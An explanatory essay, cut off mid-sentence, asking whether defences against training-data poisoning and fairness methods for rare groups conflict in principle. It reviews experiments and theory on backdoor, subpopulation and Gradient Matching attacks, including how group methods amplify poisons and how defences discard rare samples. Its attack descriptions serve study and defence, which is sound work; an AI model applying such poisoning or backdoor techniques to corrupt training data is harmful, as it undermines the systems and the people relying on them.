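# Are defences against data poisoning and fairness to under-represented groups opposed in principle, or only in current methods?

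## How poisoning defences and methods for under-represented groups work

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning defences remove suspected poisoned samples, give them less weight, or limit how much any one data contributor can change the model. Under-represented groups are legitimate parts of the population that supply few training samples and often break a pattern that most of the data follows. Separate research has developed group methods, which train models to be more accurate on such groups, usually by giving their samples more weight.

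Many defences against data poisoning discard unusual samples, while many methods for under-represented groups amplify them. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments in which each kind of method damaged what the other protects. Whether this conflict is unavoidable depends on how the methods work.

### Poisoning

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of several classes. A developer collects labelled samples, often from unvetted sources, and fits a model to them. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages with which at least three Reddit users had interacted. Anyone with a handful of Reddit accounts could have added a page to the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards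 institute, lists several large real attempts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. The corruption rate (α) is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, about 1% in many experiments.

Poisoning attackers have different goals. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance, so it tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen trigger. In BadNets, a backdoor attack from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. After training, adding the patch to an image was enough to make the model assign it to that class. Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation attacks, which reduce accuracy for one group without affecting the rest.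 With 126 poisoned points, they produced a 74% error rate on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attacker doesn't have to alter any inputs after training, because the attack affects ordinary members of the group.

Attacks also differ in who controls the labels. In a wrong-label attack, the attacker chooses both the sample and its label. The simplest version, label flipping, gives a genuine sample the wrong class. A clean-label attacker can only make small changes to the images, and a human checker would still agree with every label.

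A correctly labelled picture can harm a model through its gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model's parameters to fit that picture. An attack called Gradient Matching alters the pixels of the poisons until their combined gradient resembles the one the target image would produce if it carried the wrong label. Training on the poisons then affects the model much as training on a mislabelled target would. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) measured a 45% success rate for this attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models, when poisons made up 1% of the images and no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

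From here on, "robustness" without a qualifier means resistance to poisoning. Elsewhere the word often refers to resistance to evasion attacks, which leave the training data alone and alter the inputs to a finished model. NIST treats evasion as a separate class of attack with its own countermeasures, and it is outside the question considered here. Backdoors count as poisoning because the weakness they exploit enters during training, even though the trigger appears at test time. Papers on under-represented groups also use "group robustness" to mean accuracy on the group that fares worst.

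### Why ordinary training fails small groups

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%, show a waterbird on land, and just under 4% show a landbird on water.

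Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how badly the model does on one sample. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 means a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.2 means about 1.6. Averaging makes each group count in proportion to its size. A rule that classifies by background alone is right on 95% of the training images. A model that got all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and everything else right would be right on 98.8% of them.

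Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst, a measure called worst-group accuracy. Yet the model classified that group's training images perfectly. It had fitted those few images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of such gaps. Some groups are inherently hard to classify because they resemble another class, while ordinary training yields low accuracy on others because they are rare. The paper proves that rarity can have this effect for a family of simple distributions. As the rare group's share of the population (its group share, P₀) approaches zero, so does ordinary training's accuracy on that group, even though a classifier that is nearly perfect on every group exists.

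If every training image carries a group label, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over samples with a maximum over groups:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} loss_i(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and n_g is the number of samples in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. It draws a sample and raises the weight of that sample's group, by more when the loss is higher. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a training step whose size depends on the group's weight. A group of 56 images can therefore dominate training while its loss stays high. The method also needs strong regularisation (limits that stop the model fitting its training data perfectly), because a model with no loss on any training image has no worst group to improve. In a tuned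 comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, against 63.7% for ordinary training.

### Measuring how hard a sample is

Group labels are expensive to collect, and attackers don't label the samples they poison. Without labels, a method has to infer from the training process which samples to treat differently. It usually does this with a difficulty measure, a number computed during training that indicates how hard a sample is to learn.

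Loss is the simplest measure. Misclassification is a coarser version of it, recording only whether the model gets the sample right or wrong at a chosen point in training. Learning time is the number of passes through the data (epochs) the model needs before it gets the sample right or brings its loss down. All of these measures depend on when they are taken, because a large network trained for long enough fits nearly every sample.

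A sample's gradient is isolated if it lies far from the gradients of other samples in its class, so that it pulls the model in a different direction. Isolation is closer to a measure of how unusual a sample is than of how wrong the model is about it, and a sample can score high on one but not the other. Yang and colleagues found that the poisons responsible for an attack's success were not the samples with the highest loss. However, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues cite earlier work in which many difficulty measures correlate strongly with one another. That correlation does not show how well any of them separates a poisoned sample from a rare one.

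### Two group methods that work without training labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses misclassification to choose which training images to repeat. The developer trains a first model but stops early, before it can fit the exceptions. Every training image that this model gets wrong goes into an "error set". The developer then copies each image in the error set many times, keeps one copy of every other image, and trains a second model on the enlarged data. The developer deploys only the second model.

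On Waterbirds, the error set caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the set, against 1.2% of the data, so the filter is sensitive but imprecise. These figures imply that the set held about 257 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water, which follow the common pattern but belong to the rarer class. Copying each image in the error set 100 times, the original setting for this dataset, gives it much more influence on the second training run, whatever the reason it was included. A set of that size would supply roughly 85% of the images in every pass.

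The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%. The 72.6% baseline is higher than the 60.0% above because Liu and colleagues tuned it for the worst group. When they swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, the result barely changed, so the mix of groups seems to matter more than the particular images.

With Just Train Twice, the developer still needs group labels for a small validation set, held back from training, to choose settings such as when to stop training the first model. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5%. As few as 119 labelled validation images were enough to avoid this drop.

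GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, also starts by training an ordinary model, but it looks for groups rather than individual errors. It takes each training image's activations from the layer just before the output, which amount to a learned summary of the image, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and clusters them separately within each class. It then trains a second model with group DRO, using the clusters in place of the missing group labels. Group DRO compares the clusters' average losses, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one.

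If a model does worse on one part of a class than on another, it must represent the two parts differently in some way, so clustering those representations can separate them. In practice, standard clustering algorithms often missed the small clusters that mattered, even when these were well separated. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% without group labels, even for validation. But the procedure does not check why a cluster exists, and similar poisoned examples can form one as easily as similar images of birds.

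### A defence that removes isolated samples

EPIc, the defence of Yang and colleagues, starts from their observation that most poisons do nothing. When they attacked a model that trained from scratch with Gradient Matching, only about 8% of the poisons were needed for the attack to succeed. Those effective poisons started from different pictures, and each took its own path towards the target's gradient. Early in training they therefore ended up far from their own class and far from one another. EPIc searches for samples in that position:

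1. Train normally for a warm-up period, 10 to 30 epochs in the CIFAR-10 experiments.
2. Within each class, choose a set of "medoids", actual samples that serve as cluster centres, so that every sample's gradient lies as close as possible to that of some medoid. The medoids number 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every sample to its nearest medoid.
4. Delete each medoid to which no other sample belongs.
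5. Train on what remains for a few epochs, then go back to step 2.

A sample far from all others tends to become a medoid with no other samples assigned to it, since leaving it out of the medoids would add a large distance to the total. Full gradients of a large network are hard to work with, so EPIc uses a substitute from the last layer that takes less compute. EPIc does not restore samples it has deleted.

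With medoids at 10% of the data, EPIc cut the success rate of Gradient Matching on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 2.3%, and average test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.5%. At 30%, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time, and accuracy fell to about 87%. Average accuracy doesn't show which groups' samples account for the loss. Like a poison, an image of a waterbird on land pulls the model in a direction that few members of its class share, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that EPIc deleted such images and poisons at similar rates.

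### What defences assume about poisons

EPIc is one of many defences that assume poisons are hard to learn, or at least stand out as anomalies. Under this assumption, rare samples look as suspicious as poisoned ones.

Other defences assume the reverse, that poisoned samples are learned quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks. For six of the nine, the average loss on poisoned images fell almost to zero within two epochs, much faster than the loss on clean images. A trigger is an easy cue, and the attacker wants the model to learn it. During early training, their defence pushes a sample's loss back up whenever it falls below a threshold, which widens the gap between samples learned quickly and the rest. It then sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them. Rare samples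 are slow to learn, so they should be fairly safe from this filter. But the assumption depends on the attacker inserting many poisons. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that an attacker who can insert only a few produces samples that are hard to learn, and Li and colleagues saw the loss on poisons fall faster as the corruption rate rose.

The remaining assumption is that poisons follow a different distribution from clean data, whether or not they are hard. Defences that rely on this assumption typically need a small set of samples known to be clean, between 10 and 1,000, to compare the training data against. These trusted samples provide information from outside the suspect training set, and their value for rare groups depends on whether they include any members of those groups.

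### Three kinds of conflict

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues write that poisoning defences and methods for under-represented groups pursue "opposing goals using similar heuristics". The claim about goals is separate from the claim about heuristics, and a third possibility lies between them. Someone who calls robustness and fairness to small groups structurally opposed could mean any of the three.

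A **conflict of objectives** exists when no model does well on both goals, even if the clean data were known. Suppose a mail filter sees only subject lines. An attacker wants mail headed "Greetings, cousin" to reach inboxes, and speakers of a minority dialect use the same heading for ordinary letters. The filter must either let the attacker's mail through or block the dialect speakers' letters too. Finding out which training emails were forged would not help, because the filter cannot distinguish emails with identical subject lines. Someone has to choose between the two goals or give the filter more information than the subject line.

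In a **conflict of information**, a model that does well on both goals exists, but no learner can reliably find it from the corrupted data. Suppose that ten of 1,000 medical scans show a rare mark and are labelled "benign", and that an attacker may have changed up to ten labels. The mark could be harmless and the labels correct, or it could be a sign of cancer and the attacker could have relabelled all ten scans. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any learner must predict "benign" with the same probability in both, and in one of them it will be wrong about scans with the mark at least half the time. A good model exists for each case, and a few biopsies would provide the information needed to choose between them.

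A **conflict of methods** is the most hopeful kind, because some learner could find a good model from the available data even though present methods do not. Suppose now that the ten scans with the rare mark are genuine, and that the attacker has added ten copies of cancerous scans from the same dataset, relabelled as benign. All twenty may have high loss, so a defence that deletes high-loss samples would remove the rare patients' scans, and a group method that amplifies high-loss samples would amplify the forgeries. A search for identical scans with contradictory labels would find the forgeries and leave the rare patients' scans in place. An attacker who knew about the search would stop using copies, and might well find a forgery that can't be detected from the data. The conflict would then be one of information, although the goals and the difficulty measure were the same, so a claim that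 a conflict is of either kind means little without a statement of what the attacker can do.

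## The experiments that exposed the conflict

Most of the direct evidence that existing methods conflict comes from one project. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues first presented it at a 2023 workshop under the title "Like Oil and Water: Group Robustness and Poisoning Defenses Don't Mix". For the longer version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 and as a preprint in April 2025, they changed the ending to "Group Robustness Methods and Poisoning Defenses May Be at Odds". The new title makes a smaller claim, about methods, but weaker results can't explain the change because the main figures in the two abstracts are the same. The longer version also added a proof that, under certain assumptions, loss cannot separate poisons from rare samples.

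### Data and attacks

The team worked mainly with two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, which the model has to sort into blond and not blond. Blond men make up 0.9% of these photographs, and models trained in the ordinary way classify them poorly. Most tests used ResNet-18, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger general collection. The team ran each experiment three times, and the ± figures below are standard deviations over those runs.

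For the backdoor attack, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues took pictures from common groups, added a white square near the bottom-right corner, and relabelled them as the class that contains the smallest group. On Waterbirds, each poisoned image showed a landbird on land, with the white square and the label "waterbird". Its label and background matched those of the rarest genuine images, waterbirds on land. At a corruption rate of 1%, the training set held about 47 of these poisoned images and 56 genuine images of waterbirds on land.

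They also ran a subpopulation attack, which flipped labels at a corruption rate of 2%, and Gradient Matching, at a rate of 1%. Gradient Matching altered pictures from the smallest group to make the model misclassify five chosen images. On Waterbirds, it must have altered about 47 of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, leaving only about nine untouched.

Attack success means something different for each attack. For the backdoor, it is the share of test images that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it. For the subpopulation attack, it is the relative fall in accuracy on the targeted group, compared with a model trained on clean data. For Gradient Matching, it is the share of target images that the model misclassifies, which may include errors it would have made without any attack.

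### Group methods amplify the poisons

Both group methods picked out the poisons at least as reliably as the images they are designed to find. Just Train Twice amplified 98% to 100% of the poisons and 95% to 97% of the smallest group. GEORGE, tested only against the backdoor on Waterbirds, amplified 98.5% of the poisons and 93.4% of the smallest group. The gap of a few points means little with 47 poisons and 56 birds, but the methods clearly failed to tell the two apart. They amplified common images much less often. Just Train Twice amplified about 5% of the common groups on Waterbirds and 10% on CelebA. It amplified 35% to 39% of the landbirds on water, which are less rare than the smallest group and easier to learn.

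To measure how much this helps an attacker, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used oracle runs, in which researchers tell the method which samples are poisoned or belong to a minority. In the "ideal" case they removed every poisoned sample from the set to be amplified, and in the "worst" case they included them all. The "standard" case is the method as published.

| Method, data and attack | Attack success, ideal (%) | Attack success, standard (%) | Attack success, worst (%) | Worst-group accuracy, ideal (%) | Worst-group accuracy, standard (%) |
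|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 20.9 ± 7.9 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 78.0 ± 4.1 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 31.4 ± 6.0 | 24.0 ± 3.3 | 82.3 ± 1.5 | 61.6 ± 6.8 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, Gradient Matching | 13.3 ± 11.5 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.1 ± 3.2 |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 79.2 ± 1.1 | 79.3 ± 0.2 |
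| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 15.8 ± 3.9 | 16.5 ± 2.9 | 79.3 ± 2.1 | 77.3 ± 2.5 |

On CelebA, attack success rose from 0.3% to 97.7%, while worst-group accuracy stayed at 79% and average accuracy fell by one point. A developer who checked only accuracy, even group by group, would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

That jump compares heavily diluted poisons with heavily amplified ones, so it doesn't show how well the same backdoor would have worked under ordinary training, for which the study gives no figure. In the ideal case, one copy of each poison stays in the training data while the method copies everything else in its error set 50 times on CelebA, or 100 times on Waterbirds. The published shares imply that poisons then make up only 0.1% to 0.2% of the images in each pass, down from 1%. In the standard case, they make up about 7.5% on CelebA and 11% on Waterbirds.

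When the subpopulation attack on CelebA poisoned 1% of the data, it succeeded 14.1% of the time against Just Train Twice and 0.1% of the time against an ordinarily trained model. With 2% poisoned, the rates were 46.8% and 0.3%. This comparison with ordinary training is the fairest test of whether the group method itself creates a vulnerability, and the method clearly does. But Just Train Twice was still worth using with 1% poisoned, since worst-group accuracy was 77.9% with it and 45.0% without. With 2% poisoned, the benefit had almost gone (48.2% against 45.6%). With 0.5% or less poisoned, attack success never exceeded 6.3%, and worst-group accuracy stayed above 81%.

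The Gradient Matching result is much weaker than the others. The test used five target images, so an attack success of 20% means one misclassified image. The ideal case averaged 13.3%, which is one misclassified image in each of two runs and none in the third, so the difference between the cases is one image in one run. When the team repeated the test with 100 targets, the effect was real but small, with an attack success of 8.6% in the standard case and 5.6% in the ideal case, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

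Some of the Waterbirds figures are noisy too. Against the subpopulation attack, the standard case (31.4%) was worse than the "worst" case (24.0%). The two cases differ by only about two poisons out of 95, so the seven-point gap is probably due to chance. The gap of about 30 points between the standard and ideal cases is far too large to be explained by chance.

### How the effect varies with the attack and the settings

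Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found amplification in nearly every variation they tried, but its size differed a lot. With the Waterbirds backdoor, attack success against Just Train Twice was 3.5% when the attacker controlled 0.4% of the data, 20.4% at 1% and 59.8% at 2%. The last figure has a standard deviation of 45.9 over three runs, so the attack almost always failed in at least one run and almost always worked in at least one other. Against GEORGE, attack success at 2% was 52.5% and varied less between runs.

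ResNet-50, a larger network, was easier to attack. At 1%, the attack succeeded 70.6% of the time, against 0.9% in the ideal case. When the team trained the network from scratch instead of starting from ImageNet, the attack succeeded 34.5% of the time, but few developers would want that model because it reached only 41% worst-group accuracy and 64% average accuracy.

The attack's success also depended on the settings of Just Train Twice. Stopping the first model's training at various points between 40 and 200 epochs produced success rates between 18% and 46%. Making 20 copies of each suspect image instead of 100 raised the rate from 20.4% to 66.6%, which surprised the team. By the arithmetic above, poisons would make up about 8% of the images in each pass with 20 copies and 11% with 100, so their share of the training data can't explain the increase. Developers therefore cannot assume that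 making fewer copies is safer.

On CelebA, backdoor poisons made from pictures of any of the three common groups succeeded at least 91% of the time, but those made from pictures of blond men succeeded 0.1% of the time. A model that has learned a common group well assigns a very low probability to a flipped label on a member of that group, so the loss is high and the method amplifies the picture. But when a blond man is relabelled as not blond, the new label matches what the model already tends to predict for men.

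The main experiments assume an attacker who knows which groups are easiest to learn, but the attack can work without that knowledge. When a simulated attacker knew only the two classes, not the groups within them, the CelebA backdoor still succeeded 91% or 97% of the time, depending on the class.

Other datasets gave similar results. On Spawrious, a benchmark of artificial dog pictures, Just Train Twice amplified at least 97% of the poisons and no more than 10% of any genuine group. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested automatic feature reweighting, a group method that gives more weight to samples an ordinary model predicts poorly. With 1% of the data poisoned, a subpopulation attack succeeded 14.4% of the time against this method and 5.3% of the time against ordinary training. They name the dataset for this test as MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in their text but as CelebA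 in the table's caption. If the caption is right, all the experiments used images.

### What EPIc costs small groups

The other half of the study tested EPIc, the defence that deletes isolated samples. EPIc deleted the smallest group's images about as often as it deleted poisons. It deleted common images far less often, and images of landbirds on water at a rate in between.

In the ideal-case oracle runs, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues instead prevented EPIc from ever deleting an image from an under-represented group. In the worst-case runs, they made it delete those images as early as possible.

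| Data and attack | Worst-group accuracy, ideal (%) | Worst-group accuracy, standard EPIc (%) | Worst-group accuracy, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 |
| Waterbirds, Gradient Matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 |
| CelebA (10% sample), backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 |

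Attack success was below 1% in all of these runs except those with Gradient Matching, where it was always 13.3%. Average accuracy, the usual summary figure, was between 93% and 96% throughout, so it barely reflected what was happening to the small groups.

The CelebA drop, from 54.8% to 40.5%, is large compared with the variation between runs. The three Waterbirds drops are only 3 to 7 points, and with three runs per case, each is less than twice its standard error. All three are in the expected direction, which is some evidence that EPIc harms small groups, but they would not establish it on their own.

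The CelebA figure also can't be treated as typical, because it comes from a random tenth of the dataset. The gap between the ideal and standard cases was 9.2 points with a fifth of the images, 3.9 with half, and 2.3 with the full dataset (45.9 ± 5.8 against 43.6 ± 3.0), which is well within the noise. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues describe this as a "persistent gap", but a gap that shrinks from 14 points to 2 as data is added looks more like one that enough data could close. It may have shrunk because the number of blond men grew tenfold, though their share stayed at 0.9%, or because a larger dataset means more training steps in each epoch. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

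None of these comparisons includes a model trained without EPIc. For a rough comparison on the full CelebA, ordinarily trained models in the subpopulation tests had worst-group accuracies between 41% and 47%, and standard EPIc's 43.6% falls inside that range. The training settings may have differed, but EPIc probably did little to lower accuracy for blond men on the full dataset compared with no defence.

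### Defences that do not delete training samples

The team also tested STRIP, a defence that leaves the training data alone and tries to catch a backdoor when someone uses it. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and checks whether the model's predictions stay unusually confident, as they tend to when a trigger is controlling the outcome. When the model had been trained with Just Train Twice, no threshold caught images with the trigger without also flagging clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect the cause is the strong regularisation that group methods need, since it makes the model less confident in all its predictions. If they are right, a group method can weaken even a defence that doesn't judge how difficult training samples are.

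Their remaining tests involve federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server. The server normally averages the updates. The team simulated 100 users, ten of whom took part in each round, and replaced the average with rules designed to limit the influence of outliers. One rule takes the median update for each model parameter. Another, the trimmed mean, discards the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter and averages the other six. SparseFed changes only a small fraction of the parameters in each step, less than 5% in these tests.

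Worst-group accuracy was 23.7 points lower under the median than under plain averaging, and 45.7 points lower under the trimmed mean. SparseFed lowered it by 45.4 points, or by 42.7 with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. In another test with momentum, where only one user in ten held any images from the small groups, it fell by 55.1 points.

These are the largest losses in the whole study, but they are hard to interpret. The SparseFed figures have standard deviations between 21 and 28 points. Average accuracy also fell by 11 to 19 points under SparseFed and the trimmed mean, so those models got worse overall, not only for small groups. The median gives the cleanest result, because worst-group accuracy dropped by 23.7 ± 7.3 points while average accuracy did not fall. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues do not report attack success for any of the federated tests, so it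 is impossible to tell how much protection the defences gave in return for the lost accuracy.

### Using both kinds of method together

If each method damages what the other protects, an obvious remedy is to use one to correct the other. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this with the 1% backdoor on Waterbirds. They ran EPIc first and stopped it at epoch 3, 5 or 7, since it flags more samples the longer it runs. They left the flagged images in the training data but barred Just Train Twice from copying them.

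| Use of EPIc | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0 ± 4.1 | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 86.7 ± 1.2 |
| Stopped at epoch 3 | 76.5 ± 3.8 | 14.8 ± 4.0 | 91.9 ± 0.3 |
| Stopped at epoch 5 | 73.4 ± 7.4 | 6.7 ± 1.7 | 82.8 ± 7.3 |
| Stopped at epoch 7 | 42.3 ± 6.6 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 93.4 ± 0.2 |
| Oracle run: flags only the poisons | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |

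Getting attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. By epoch 7, EPIc had flagged so many of the waterbirds on land that Just Train Twice had few left to amplify. The model with attack success below 1% also has the highest average accuracy in the table, so a developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the model that is least accurate on the smallest group.

The results in the middle of the table are better than the team's conclusion that the attempt failed would suggest. Stopping at epoch 5 cut attack success by two thirds, to 6.7%, and lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points, which is less than the standard deviation. Whether 6.7% is acceptable depends on the application. An attacker who can submit many images with the trigger needs only one to get through, so the rate might be far too high for a malware filter. The collapse happens between epochs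 5 and 7, and the team did not test a stopping point between them.

In the oracle run, the second model did well on both measures, so a network of this type can satisfy both goals on this data once someone has identified the poisons.

These experiments also tested only two methods, combined in one way. EPIc looks for isolated samples and Just Train Twice for misclassified ones, and here both picked out the same images. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that four other group methods would have the same problem, because they rely on related signs of difficulty such as disagreement between models. They did not test those methods, or defences built on the assumption that poisons are easy to learn.

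### Earlier and later evidence

Jagielski and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a defence can discard the wrong people's data. They examined TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model to the samples with the lowest loss and drops the rest. Their example used logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Poisoned samples aimed at one group moved the boundary so far that TRIM treated the group's genuine samples as poisoned and dropped them, which made the attack more damaging. This is worse than a trade-off, because the group loses accuracy and the developer gains no security.

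Two years later, *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a broader range of defences and reported that many of them gained robustness by treating some subpopulations worse. This result matters here because it doesn't depend on EPIc, though it does depend on how the paper defines a subpopulation.

The likely form of their measure appears in Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), the documentation of a toolkit for testing attacks and defences. A separate, previously trained model produces a representation of every image, and the toolkit splits each class into typical and atypical images according to how well they fit the clusters in that representation. For a defence that filters the training data, the bias within a class is:

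bias = (removed from part 1 / size of part 1) − (removed from part 2 / size of part 2)

If a filter removes 30 of 100 atypical images and 90 of 900 typical ones, the bias is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A second measure applies the same formula to the images that the finished model classifies correctly. Nobody has to label groups with this approach, but "minority" then means "atypical", so a defence that removes atypical samples will score badly almost by definition. Someone would still have to check whether the atypical images belong to a group that anyone has reason to protect. Waterbirds and CelebA avoid this problem because their groups are known.

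No independent replication of the experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues seems to have appeared by late 2026. Later work has addressed the question indirectly. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, reviewed how protections against different risks interact. They cite earlier findings that removing outliers can remove too many records from minority groups, and several methods that correct for this by adjusting the outlier scores. Those corrections use a recorded attribute such as sex or race, which Just Train Twice and GEORGE do without.

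Duddu and colleagues also propose a quick way to predict whether two protections will conflict. For protections applied at different stages, they check whether the later one removes a weakness that the earlier one deliberately uses, such as the backdoors that some watermarks rely on. By this check, cleaning the data before training should be compatible with a fairness method applied during training. But the procedure doesn't test for the problem in the EPIc experiments, where the defence discards samples that the fairness method needs.

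Two papers from 2026 deal with rare classes rather than rare groups within a class. According to *RPP* (2026), existing backdoor defences become less reliable when some classes are much smaller than others. Many of them estimate what normal data looks like from the whole training set, so the large classes dominate the estimate and the defences miss triggers in the small ones. EPIc has the opposite problem, mistaking rare genuine images for poisons. A small group could suffer from both errors, with its genuine samples removed and the poisoned ones kept.

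*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports the more encouraging result, for a defence that assumes backdoors are easy to learn. The defence adds a small side branch to the network to absorb easy patterns, then moves the legitimate ones back to the main branch. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with very uneven class sizes, accuracy on each class stayed close to that of models trained on clean data. The paper's explanation is that the side branch has too little capacity to learn the rare classes, so the main branch learns them instead. The result fits the expectation of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues that defences of this sort would spare small groups, but it does not yet test it, because every rare traffic sign has its own label, while a waterbird on land shares its label with hundreds of waterbirds on water.

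## The view that the goals are opposed in principle

These experiments tested particular methods, and a better method might avoid the problems they exposed. The strongest version of the view that the goals are opposed in principle holds that no method could. A learner, meaning any procedure that turns training data into a classifier, has only that data to work from. If an attacker can make two different situations produce the same data, no learner can get both right, and when a group is small, a few forged records are enough to do this.

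Recent papers connect the two goals in general terms. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a way for many participants to train a model together, states that "group fairness and adversarial robustness are not independent objectives". Its reason is that an attacker can exploit any fairness-aware rule for combining the participants' contributions. That makes the goals interdependent, which is a weaker claim than saying they are opposed. The argument from identical data is the one that might show they are opposed.

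### Copying a small group with the opposite labels

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of the attack, in which the attacker adds a copy of every training example from a small group, but with the opposite label.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and 80 of the loans went to members of a small community. An attacker adds 80 forged records, each a copy of one of the community's records with the outcome reversed. The forgeries make up 0.8% of the enlarged file. An analyst would notice that one record in each pair is false, because a loan can't have been both repaid and defaulted on, but couldn't tell which one from the file. If all 80 true outcomes had been the reverse, the attacker could have forged the other record in each pair and produced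 the same file.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that a contradictory pair proves the attacker supplied at least one of its two examples, and they construct learning problems in which this clue helps a lot. It doesn't help with the lender's file, because the pairs there are symmetrical, and deleting all of them would delete all of the community's records. Searching for contradictions worked in the earlier example of copied cancer scans because the attacker had copied common scans and left the rare ones alone.

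As with the ten marked scans, any learner must treat the two situations alike, so in at least one of them it is wrong about at least half the community on average. Collecting more loan records doesn't help if the attacker's share of them stays the same, and neither does using a more flexible classifier.

An attacker who controls too little data to copy a whole group can still copy part of it. With 1% of the data, an attacker can contradict about a fifth of a group that makes up 5% of the population. By the same reasoning, any learner will then be wrong about at least a tenth of the group, on average, in one of the two situations.

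A fairness requirement can spread the damage to everyone else. One such requirement, equalised odds, says that a classifier must approve good applicants at the same rate in both groups, and bad applicants at the same rate in both groups. After the copying attack, any classifier appears to approve the small group's good and bad applicants at a single rate, p, because the two sets of records are identical. To satisfy the requirement, it must also approve the large group's good and bad applicants at rate p. If half the large group are good applicants, its error rate there is ½(1 − p) + ½p, or 50%, whatever p is. Blum and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a tiny share of the data can reduce the classifier to coin-tossing for almost the whole population. (For some other definitions of fairness, they show that randomised classifiers limit the loss.)

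This is the clearest case in which requiring fairness reduces robustness, since without the requirement only the small group would suffer. But a classifier based on the true outcomes could satisfy equalised odds and make no mistakes. The loss of robustness comes from enforcing equalised odds on data that includes forged records.

### Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021), Konstantinov and Lampert turned this kind of reasoning into exact bounds. (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", learning is the standard theory of what a learner can guarantee from samples.) They adapted a proof technique that Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, called the method of induced distributions. In this method, one builds two populations that need different classifiers, then shows that an attacker can make their training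 data identical.

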